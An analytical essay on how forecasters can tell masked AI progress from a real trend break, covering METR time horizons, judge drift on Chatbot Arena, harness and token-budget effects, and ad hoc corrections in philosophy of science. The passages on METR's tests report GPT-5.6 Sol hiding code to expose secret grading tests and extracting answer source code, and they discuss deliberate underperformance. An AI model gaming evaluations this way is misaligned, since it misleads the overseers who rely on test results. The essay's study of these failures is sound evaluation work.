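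METR had not tested its oldest models on the new tasks, so it couldn't compare the two versions over the whole period. Instead, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. The horizon in this hybrid series doubled every 196 days, the same as in the old series. This suggests that the new tasks hadn't changed the long-run trend, but it is a weak test of recent progress, because the three old models are so early and have such short horizons that they largely determine the slope of the line. Running several recent models on both sets of tasks is a stricter check, since any change in a model's horizon between the two sets must come from the tasks or the test set-up.

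METR released a larger update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, it includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. The continued growth is evidence that the shortage of long tasks was not hiding a plateau, at least for work that a computer can check.

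### How long the long tasks really are

Longer tasks are also harder to time. METR measures a task's length by averaging the times of the people who completed it, and it used an estimate when nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included, which widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

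However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, or at most 12 days for a horizon that doubles every four months. This is because an error that makes all tasks look half as long halves every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

An error that grows with task length would change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, though he couldn't test this. If the people on the longest tasks worked twice as fast as those on the short ones, a task that should count as 32 hours would count as 16. The newest models' horizons would then be half as long as they should be, while the oldest models' horizons would be unchanged, so the trend would be missing one doubling. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. AI wrote practically all the code for his analysis,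 which is another reason for someone to repeat it.

### Judges who become harder to please

For open-ended work, people often have to judge whether an answer is good enough, and their standards can change. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed, such as dated releases that the developer had promised not to update.

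They model a voter who sees two answers of quality q₁ and q₂ and has a minimum standard r. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

If r rises, this happens more often even though the answers are as good as before. Within a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

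Harder questions seem to explain only part of the rise. The public data contain no prompts, so Chen and colleagues relied on labels for language, subject and difficulty. Controlling for these and for conversation length reduced the rise only to 1.57 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. A change in who was voting can't account for the rise either, because votes from the same internet address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although several people can share an address. Newcomers were also harsher on their first vote than earlier newcomers had been, which suggests that they had already got used to better AI elsewhere.

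The effect on apparent progress was large. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A forecaster who measured progress by how often people found an answer acceptable would have seen none in those 15 months. But the models had improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023.

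For unchanged pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes had risen by 17.8 points over the same 15 months, with a standard error of 2.7. Subtracting that from 20.6% suggests voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time in August 2024. This assumes the shift was the same for strong and weak models, which is reasonable because Chen and colleagues found similar monthly rises for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs. The 3% is still a rough figure.

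Choosing the better of two answers doesn't require a fixed standard, and those choices were more stable. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change (±1.9 points), while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. That share did fall in the first months of the data, when the site had few votes and a small set of models. Where the data allow it, a forecaster should therefore measure progress by comparing old and new models directly.

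If only approval ratings are available, the tester can keep some unchanged models in the pool and use them to measure the drift. Chen and colleagues tried this for each frequently judged model by estimating the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracting it from the model's own results. The average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method requires keeping old models running and mixing their answers with the new ones without telling the judges. A company that tracks customer satisfaction with only its latest model can't tell whether the release is weak or customers have become more demanding.

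## Check whether the test drew out what the model can do

A model can still score low on a benchmark with sound questions and plenty of room for higher scores if the tester runs the model badly. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that draw out what a model can do. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that gives the model each task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. To find out whether one of these conditions lowered a score, a tester changes only that condition and reruns the same tasks.

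| Condition | How it can lower the score | Rerun that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The software discards notes or lacks a tool the model needs | The same model and budget in a second harness |
| Budget of tokens or time | The run stops before the model finishes | The same harness at several budgets |
| Technical failures | A bug, timeout or missing file ruins the run | The broken runs again, for every model in the comparison |
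| Safety filters | The model refuses, or a filter blocks its answer | The same tasks on a version without filters |
| Scoring rule for cheating | The tester marks every cheating attempt as a failure | The same tasks with the loopholes closed |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model does worse than it could | Other tests of the same skill, with a review of the model's written reasoning |

### Two scores on the same day

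ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model scores well if it solves them in about as few actions as people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the day OpenAI began releasing it.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide what to write in its visible notes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own memory features. These keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise long conversations (compaction) instead of cutting them off. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

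OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra now support it.

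A trend line that includes Sol's 7.8% should use 62.7% for Astra, a gain of 55 points, because both scores come from the Standard harness. The comparison that spread in the news was 99.9% against 7.8%, a gain of 92 points, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage had used it. About 40% of that 92-point gain came from changing the harness. When both models use their provider's settings, the gain is about 60 points, from Sol's 38.3% to Astra's 98.6% at the same reasoning setting, although Sol played the public games and Astra a semi-private set.

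The 99.9% score is the better guide to what a customer can do with Astra. It can also start a second trend line, since ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The second line is useful because an unchanged harness can still become less fair. If developers train each new model to rely more on its stored reasoning, the Standard harness will lower newer models' scores more than older ones'. A shortfall that appeared only on the Standard line would suggest this.

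A model can also do worse in its developer's own harness. METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, using METR's usual harness. With OpenAI's Codex harness, the estimate was below an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks.

### Broken runs and refused tasks

METR also read many of the failed runs from an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some failures came from the model's own mistakes, but METR judged seven of the tasks to be flawed, because their instructions were ambiguous or assumed a tool the model didn't have. Excluding those seven raised the model's time horizon from 162 minutes to 208.

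The correction barely changes the gain between the two models, because the faulty tasks had shortened both horizons. GPT-5, released three months earlier, had a horizon of 137 minutes, so correcting only the newer model's result raises the gain from 18% to 52%. But when METR removed the same seven tasks from GPT-5's results, its horizon also rose by about 28%, to roughly 175 minutes, which brings the gain back to 19%. The faulty tasks therefore caused none of the shortfall a forecaster might have seen between the two models.

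Correcting only the older model's result would have caused the opposite mistake. A forum commenter quotes 161 minutes for GPT-5 after an earlier review of its failures, which presumably excluded different tasks. Comparing that figure with the newer model's uncorrected 162 minutes would have implied almost no progress in three months. METR also warns that reviewing only failed runs biases the result upwards, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness.

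Sometimes the model itself is faulty. Partway through the same evaluation, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and advised rerunning the tests. A forecaster who sees a weak early result should check whether the tester repeated the test on the final version.

Refusals are harder for outsiders to measure. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model and a "railfree" version, a name that suggests OpenAI had removed the safety restrictions. Running both on the same tasks would show how many points the restrictions take off the score. A tester with only the public model can count the refusals and work out a range. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100 and refuses 10, it would have solved between 60 and 70 without refusals, or about 67 if the refused tasks were as hard as the rest. The tester needs the same count for the older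 model, because stricter filters on the newer one can hide a real gain in a field such as hacking or biology.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's tests of Sol had a different problem because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

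METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest estimates are about 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

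A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can set the horizon too low. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a loophole. Excluding the attempt avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

By the usual rule, Sol looks disappointing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that its 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier, and below Claude Mythos. METR believed Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend. The scores are useful evidence, but a forecaster checking whether the trend still holds can't use the trend itself as evidence, since that assumes the answer.

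Scoring cheating by the same rule every time doesn't solve the problem if newer models cheat more. Among 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR confirmed 14 cases of cheating, and marking those runs as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, a factor of 1.4. For Sol, the same choice changed the horizon by a factor of at least 24. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so a tester could close the known loopholes, state plainly what the task forbids, and run both models again.

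A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested. METR (2025) reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and judged this unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, but called its evidence weak. The model's scores on other benchmarks were also consistent with its time horizon. A model that held back only on one evaluator's tests should score noticeably better on others, but consistent scores can't rule out that a model holds back on every test.

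### How a token budget can hide progress

Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools, can use millions of tokens on a single attempt, so testers set a limit to control the cost. METR once allowed 2 million tokens. Answering questions on METR's behalf in a forum comment, Sato said METR chose this limit because agents stopped improving well before they reached it, but that the choice was "possibly outdated".

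The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since found in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the token budget matters a great deal for hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

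AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the likely reason. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens an agent needs, even in the successful attempt that uses the fewest. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that separate a new model from an old one. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

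An invented example shows how this can make a better model look stalled.

| Tokens allowed | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| 10 million | 45% | 58% | 13 points |
| 100 million | 46% | 72% | 26 points |

If the trend predicted a gain of 12 points, a tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would report a 10-point shortfall, while one who continued to 10 million would find no shortfall.

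AISI's measurements show the same pattern on a real trend. The best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours on AISI's shorter hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A trend 60% steeper than that would double the horizon every 2.9 months, so it would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

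AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its main series to keep results comparable over time, and accepts that this understates what models can do. The limit also keeps the test difficult. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the limit, and without it AISI could no longer calculate their time horizons reliably. The 14-hour estimate is therefore much less certain than the direction of the effect.

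### Which benchmarks need a bigger budget

Hacking may be unusually sensitive to the token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than usual on five other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
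| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming tests by about 25%. The gains on those tests were small because the usual budgets already capture most of that improvement. A forecaster who blames the budget for a weak SWE-Bench Pro score therefore needs to know how many tokens the tester allowed.

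McFadyen and colleagues also suggest a way to tell whether a budget was too small, using only the runs that the tester already has. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The value g is the number of points that another tenfold increase in budget would add if the curve kept its slope. If a model had reached 57% halfway through its budget and 60% at the end, g would be about 10, and the published score would be well below what the model could do. They treat a g under 1 as a sign that the curve has nearly flattened. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models flattened early, while those for the later models mostly kept rising.

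The number of attempts also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to each question and counted the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 when the software reported whether each answer was right. Comparing an old score obtained one way with a new score obtained the other could hide more than a year's progress, or show that much progress where there was none.

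### How a rising budget can hide a stall

An unchanged model can also score higher when it is given more inference compute, the computing power it uses while answering. In his post on reinforcement learning (RL) that discussed GPT-4.5, Ord compared the gains from more inference compute with those from more RL during training. He read the gains from OpenAI's published charts of its reasoning models o1 and o3, which show scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students. The last column converts his readings to log-odds, as for SWE-bench Verified.

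| What increased | Increase | Score | Log-odds gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 1.39 |
| RL compute, o1 | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 0.69 |
| RL compute, o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 0.76 |

A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ten times as much RL compute therefore improves the score about as much as letting the model use three times as many tokens, and matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

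Ord argued that scaling up RL had seemed inexpensive only because companies started with so little of it. Raising RL from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% adds about 9% to the total cost of training. Once RL and pre-training use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL makes training 5.5 times as expensive. In October 2025, he thought the leading companies were close to using equal amounts, and he concluded that most further gains from compute would have to come from inference. Companies pay for inference every time someone uses the model, rather than once as with training.

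If he is right, a chart of scores can keep rising after the models have stopped improving. At the inference slope in the table, a company that tested the same model each year with ten times as many tokens could report 20%, then 50%, then 80%. Even simple repetition raises scores. Suppose a tester makes one attempt with the old budget and ten with the new one. The best of all eleven is ten times as likely to come from the larger group, which is a lead of 400 points on chess's Elo scale. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems against this baseline, on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but their gains per tenfold increase eventually shrank, so at large budgets a long run no longer scaled better than many separate attempts.

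The evidence for Ord's slopes is weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so he had to infer their range, and the slopes come from one company's models on one kind of test. It is also hard to separate the gains due to RL from those due to inference, because RL taught the models to use long chains of reasoning well. Ord accepts this but still attributes most of the improvement to the longer chains. Commenters on the post added that RL for language models was new and that companies might find much more efficient methods. Another replied that nobody can predict a breakthrough from the amount of money spent looking for one.

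The steady rise of the ECI up to September 2026 doesn't show whether the models themselves improved, because the index takes each model's best result and companies may have achieved those results by using more tokens. Tests at equal token budgets are better evidence. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed this way, and on four of them needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve. This suggests that the models themselves improved between May 2025 and March 2026, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

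### The same conditions for both models

A forecaster should compare the old and new models under the same conditions, or correct both scores. According to Sato, METR reran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an updated set of tasks to keep a chart of recent models consistent. It also ran the newer o3 and o4-mini on the original tasks to add them to the original trend line.

Rerunning the old model isn't always possible. When METR introduced its revised tasks in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest would have needed different software to use the tools. If the old model can't be rerun, the only direct comparison is to run the new model under the old conditions. The cost is usually manageable. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at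 each.

Correcting both scores by the same amount works only when the condition affects both models equally. METR's seven faulty tasks came close to this, raising two horizons by 28% each. Token budgets affect models unequally because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a correction estimated on last year's model will be too small for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing both models across a wide range of equal budgets. If the new model falls short at small budgets and catches up at large ones, the token limit was hiding its progress. If it falls just as far short at every budget, and in more than one harness, the test conditions probably don't explain the shortfall.

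## Decide how much allowance to make

After checking the inputs, the benchmark and the test conditions, a forecaster may have three or four masking factors, each with a rough size. The allowance is the total of those sizes. Adding them up is simple, but forecasters can easily count one cause twice, correct the new model's score but not the old one's, or keep finding excuses until they have explained away the whole shortfall.

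### Put every correction in the same units

Corrections may be a ratio of training compute, a few percentage points on a benchmark, or a longer time horizon, but all of them can be converted to the capability units that Ho and colleagues use. For compute, the correction is k ln r, where k is the slope of 0.168 used for GPT-4.5 and r is the compute the forecast assumed divided by the compute the developer used. For a time horizon, their fit implies dividing the natural log of the ratio of the new horizon to the old one by 3.69, so the 28% increase that METR got by removing seven faulty tasks is about 0.07 units. For a benchmark score, the correction is the change in log-odds divided by the benchmark's slope. Equal gains in percentage points can therefore be different corrections. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, going from 47% to 53% adds 0.08 units, while going from 90% to 96% adds 0.33.

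The conversion also has error. Ho and colleagues' formula explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40, so a correction on a new benchmark with few results needs a wider range. Corrections are also smaller when the gain is measured on an index. If four benchmarks contribute equally to a capability estimate, a fault worth 0.08 on one of them changes the estimate by only about 0.02.

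### A worked example

In this invented example, a forecaster expected a new model to gain 0.60 units over its predecessor, with 0.39 from ten times the compute and 0.21 from better methods. On the only benchmark run on both models, the new model gained 0.25. The shortfall is 0.35, with a standard error of 0.10.

The forecaster learns that compute grew only fourfold. The missing factor of 2.5 corresponds to 0.168 × ln 2.5, or 0.15 units. Ho and colleagues' lowest and highest values of k would give 0.11 and 0.18, so an error of 0.03 is reasonable. An audit finds that faulty questions lowered the new model's score by 6 points, from 53% to 47%. The model's score was still rising when its runs reached the token limit, so the forecaster also estimates what a higher limit would have added.

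| | Capability units | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Smaller training run | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Faulty questions | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Token cap | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Allowance | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Remainder | 0.06 | 0.12 |

If the errors are independent, the allowance's error is √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0.05²), or 0.07, and the remainder's is √(0.10² + 0.07²), or 0.12. Errors that share a source are less likely to offset each other. If the forecaster converted two corrections with the same wrong slope, for instance, both would be too large or both too small. In the worst case, all three errors go in the same direction, so the allowance's error is their sum, 0.12, and the remainder's is 0.16.

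The token correction is the weakest of the three because it extrapolates a curve. Rerunning both models with more tokens would measure the effect directly. If the rerun gave 0.05 ± 0.02, the remainder would become 0.07 ± 0.11. That is hardly more precise than before, because most of the error comes from the shortfall itself. Even a perfect allowance would leave the remainder uncertain by 0.10. At that point, a forecaster would learn more by testing the models on additional benchmarks than by refining the corrections.

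### Causes that overlap

The most common way to count a cause twice is to correct both the forecast and the result for it. A forecaster who learns that compute grew only fourfold can lower the expected gain from 0.60 to 0.45, or leave it at 0.60 and include 0.15 in the allowance, but doing both subtracts the missing compute twice. Similarly, Epoch already corrects the Epoch Capabilities Index for known faulty questions, so a shortfall on the index needs no further allowance for them. A small model and a small training run may also be the same cause, since training compute is proportional to the number of parameters.

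Overlapping faults are harder to handle. Suppose a model failed 10 questions that had faulty tests and 8 on which it hit the token limit, with 3 questions counted in both groups. Adding the two counts gives 18 lost questions, but there are only 15. Fixing each problem in a separate rerun gives an undercount. Repairing the tests alone recovers at most 7 questions and raising the limit alone recovers at most 5, for a total of 12, because the 3 with both problems still fail each time. To measure the full effect, the tester has to repair the tests and raise the limit in the same rerun.

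### Correct the older model too

In the example, the faulty questions probably lowered the older model's score too. It would have got most of them wrong anyway, so suppose it lost only 2 points, which is 0.03 units at its level. The faults then reduced the gain by only 0.05 units. The allowance falls to 0.26, and the remainder rises from 0.06 to 0.09.

A dispute among economists about a productivity slowdown shows how much this step can matter. Output per hour in US business grew by about 3.25% a year from 1995 to 2004, then growth slowed by more than 1.75 percentage points. Some economists suspected that official statistics were missing the benefits of new information technology. Brookings' *The productivity slump* points out that this would explain the slowdown only if the statistics were missing more than before.

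Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, corrected productivity growth for measurement errors before and after 2004. Their adjustments raised growth in both periods, but by more in the earlier one, so the slowdown became slightly larger. Official prices for computers and communications equipment had become somewhat less accurate, but the United States was making far less of that equipment, so the errors had less effect on its measured output. Rapid globalisation had also led the statistics to understate imports, which inflated growth from 1995 to 2004 by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and they corrected for this too.

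They excluded much of the value of free services such as search engines and social media, because these benefit people mostly in their leisure time and the slowdown was in what businesses produce per hour of work. An allowance for an AI model must likewise be limited to the kind of gain that fell short. A new model may be cheaper, faster or more pleasant to use than its predecessor, but those improvements can't make up for a shortfall in measured capability.

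The Brookings condition also limits how long one masking factor can explain weak results. A token cap that lowers every new model's score by 0.06 units reduces only the first gain measured after it takes effect. To explain three shortfalls of 0.06 in a row, the cap would have to lower the successive models' scores by 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18. A fault that reduced gains throughout the years used to fit the trend is already reflected in the trend's slope, so it needs no allowance unless it has got worse.

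### How to read a remainder near zero

With both models corrected, the remainder in the example is 0.09 ± 0.12, less than one standard error from zero. The forecaster can therefore explain the result without a trend break, but this doesn't show that the trend held. With four times the compute, the new model should have gained 0.45 units. If a break had cut that gain by a third, the expected remainder would be 0.15, and 0.09 is closer to 0.15 than to zero.

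A forecaster who had given masking a 70% chance and a break of this size 30% should move only slightly, to 67% and 33%. Without the correction to the older model, the remainder of 0.06 would have moved the probabilities the other way, to 73% and 27%. The evidence is weak because a change of 0.03 units can reverse its direction.

Mistakes that cancel can also produce a remainder near zero. If the token cap had no effect, the 0.06 credited to it would hide a real loss of the same size. When the corrections add up to more than the shortfall, the forecaster should report a negative remainder instead of reducing the allowance to match the shortfall. A large negative remainder suggests that some corrections are too large or that the model beat the trend.

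Only 0.11 of the 0.26 units allowed is capability that the new model has but the test failed to register, and the other 0.15 is capability the model lacks.

### How allowances can rescue any trend

To predict a score from a scaling trend, a forecaster has to assume that their estimate of the developer's compute is right, that the benchmark marks answers correctly, and that the tester ran the model well. When the score comes out low, the trend or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the low score alone doesn't show which.

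Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can only test a hypothesis together with many others, so a failed prediction can't show which one is wrong. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, and added that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the practical problem with two episodes from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

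The same reasoning succeeded once and failed once, so a ban on rescuing theories would have been a mistake. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, offered a way to judge a series of rescues. Scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions around it. He called the series progressive if each adjustment predicts something new and observations confirm at least some of those predictions, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he liked to cite Marxism as a degenerating case because its defenders explained each failed prediction with accounts "cooked up after the event".

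For a scaling trend, the hard core is the claim that capability still rises at the old rate with compute and better methods, and the allowances are the protective belt. The explanation that the token cap held the model back is a progressive adjustment, because it predicts that a larger token budget will help the new model more than the old one. The explanation that the company must have been saving its best work for the next release accounts for the low score just as well, but it predicts nothing that anyone can check now.

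Lakatos was more tolerant than a forecaster can be. In one of his imaginary cases, an astronomer finds no planet where the theory requires one and suggests that a dust cloud is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, the astronomer blames the satellite's instruments. Lakatos counted even this as progress, provided each proposal was testable and some eventually succeeded. He set no deadline for that success and accepted that a degenerating programme could recover.

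His history of William Prout's hypothesis shows how long such patience might have to last. In 1815 Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's was measured at 35.5, so his followers blamed impure samples. In 1886 the chemist William Crookes was still arguing, correctly, that something was masking the pattern, but the specific explanations he proposed turned out to be false. The right explanation came only after 1910, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy developed the idea that elements which no chemical reaction can separate may still differ physically. Chlorine was a mixture of such elements.

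A forecaster can't wait indefinitely to find out whether something unidentified is masking progress. Suspecting that it is gives a reason to keep some probability on the old trend, but the suspected effect can't be measured, so it doesn't belong in the allowance.

### Rules that limit excuses

A factor should enter the allowance only if there is evidence for it besides the shortfall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper called an explanation ad hoc if it was introduced to remove a particular difficulty and can't be tested independently. Independent evidence could be logs showing that runs stopped at the token limit, or an audit of the questions by people who don't know how the new model scored.

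A forecaster also has to base the size of each correction on something other than the shortfall. In the example, setting the token correction at 0.12 would have left a remainder of exactly zero before accounting for the older model. That perfect fit would not show that the correction was right, because the forecaster would have chosen the number to produce it. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, in *Introduction Novel Predictions*, attribute a general version of this rule to the philosopher John Worrall, who holds that data support a theory only if they are independent of the data used to set its adjustable numbers.

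Compute estimates leave particularly wide room for adjustment. For GPT-4.5, the choice of estimate could change the expected gain by almost 0.3 units. Forecasters should therefore write down their compute estimate, and the method for each correction, before they see the score. They can revise an estimate when new evidence about compute arrives, but not because the score was disappointing.

Forecasters also need to look just as hard for factors that *inflated* the gain, such as leaked answers or a better harness for the new model. Suppose a forecaster considers ten possible factors that had no effect, and estimates each with a standard error of 0.05. About half the estimates will be positive. If the forecaster kept only those, the total allowance would average 0.20 units, more than half the shortfall in the example. Keeping all ten would give an average of zero, with a standard error of 0.16.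 In the worked example, if the new model had used a harness that added 0.04 units and the old model hadn't, the remainder would rise again, from 0.09 to 0.13.

Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what result would count against each explanation. Byrne and colleagues had a good test of whether poor measurement caused the productivity slowdown. If it did, the slowdown should have been concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure. Instead, it was especially large in wholesale and retail trade and other industries with relatively good statistics. Similarly, if faulty questions caused a model's shortfall, the shortfall should shrink on benchmarks with sound questions.

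The token correction of 0.06 ± 0.05 is too vague to refute easily. It is compatible with no effect, so almost any plausible rerun would seem to agree with it. The forecaster could commit to a more specific prediction, such as "with ten times the tokens, the new model will gain at least 0.03 units more than the old one". If both models gained the same amount in the rerun, the forecaster would remove the 0.06 from the allowance, and the remainder in the example would rise from 0.09 to 0.15.

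### Factors found only because of the shortfall

Applying these rules too strictly would rule out good explanations, because people often discover real masking factors only when they investigate a disappointing score. OpenAI, for example, audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that its model kept failing, much as astronomers look for an unseen planet when a known one strays from its predicted orbit.

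Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it matters if a hypothesis came before or after the data. In the 1840s John Stuart Mill dismissed the idea that successful predictions deserve special weight. John Maynard Keynes later argued that a hypothesis proposed before the data usually seems stronger because its author had other grounds for it, and that those grounds, rather than the timing, are what support it. Colin Howson gave an example in which fitting a hypothesis to the data is harmless. Someone draws a ticket from an urn and puts it back many times, then estimates the proportion of black tickets from the draws. The draws support the estimate very well even though it was built from them.

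Howson's example works because the estimation method was settled beforehand and the data determine the answer. Corrections for compute can meet that condition, since the formula k ln r doesn't depend on when the forecaster learns r. A search through failed runs for something to blame doesn't meet it, because the searcher can choose what to count and when to stop.

The best remedy is to measure a late discovery on data that wasn't used to find it. If a tester notices a bug while reading half of the failed runs, they can use the other half to estimate how often it occurs. The tester should also apply the same search to the older model and, ideally, to a recent model that met the trend. If the model that met the trend had just as many broken runs, the bug is part of normal testing and explains little of the shortfall.

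Until someone makes those checks, the forecaster can weight the factor's effect by the probability that it applies. Suppose there is an even chance that a newly found bug affected the score, and that it would account for 0.06 units if it did. Its average effect is 0.03, and the uncertainty about whether it affected the score adds an error of 0.03. Including it would lower the remainder in the example from 0.09 to 0.06. If a rerun later confirms the bug, the forecaster can replace the weighted effect with the measured one.

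Forecasters can also record their allowances and compare them with later reruns. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined two people who make the same forecast for the hundredth toss of a coin. One has correctly predicted the first 99 tosses, while the other has only watched them. Most people would trust the first, and Maher argued that they are right to, because the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Similarly, a forecaster whose past allowances matched the reruns deserves some trust on a new one that nobody can check yet. If the reruns usually showed half the claimed effect, the forecaster should halve the next allowance before subtracting it.

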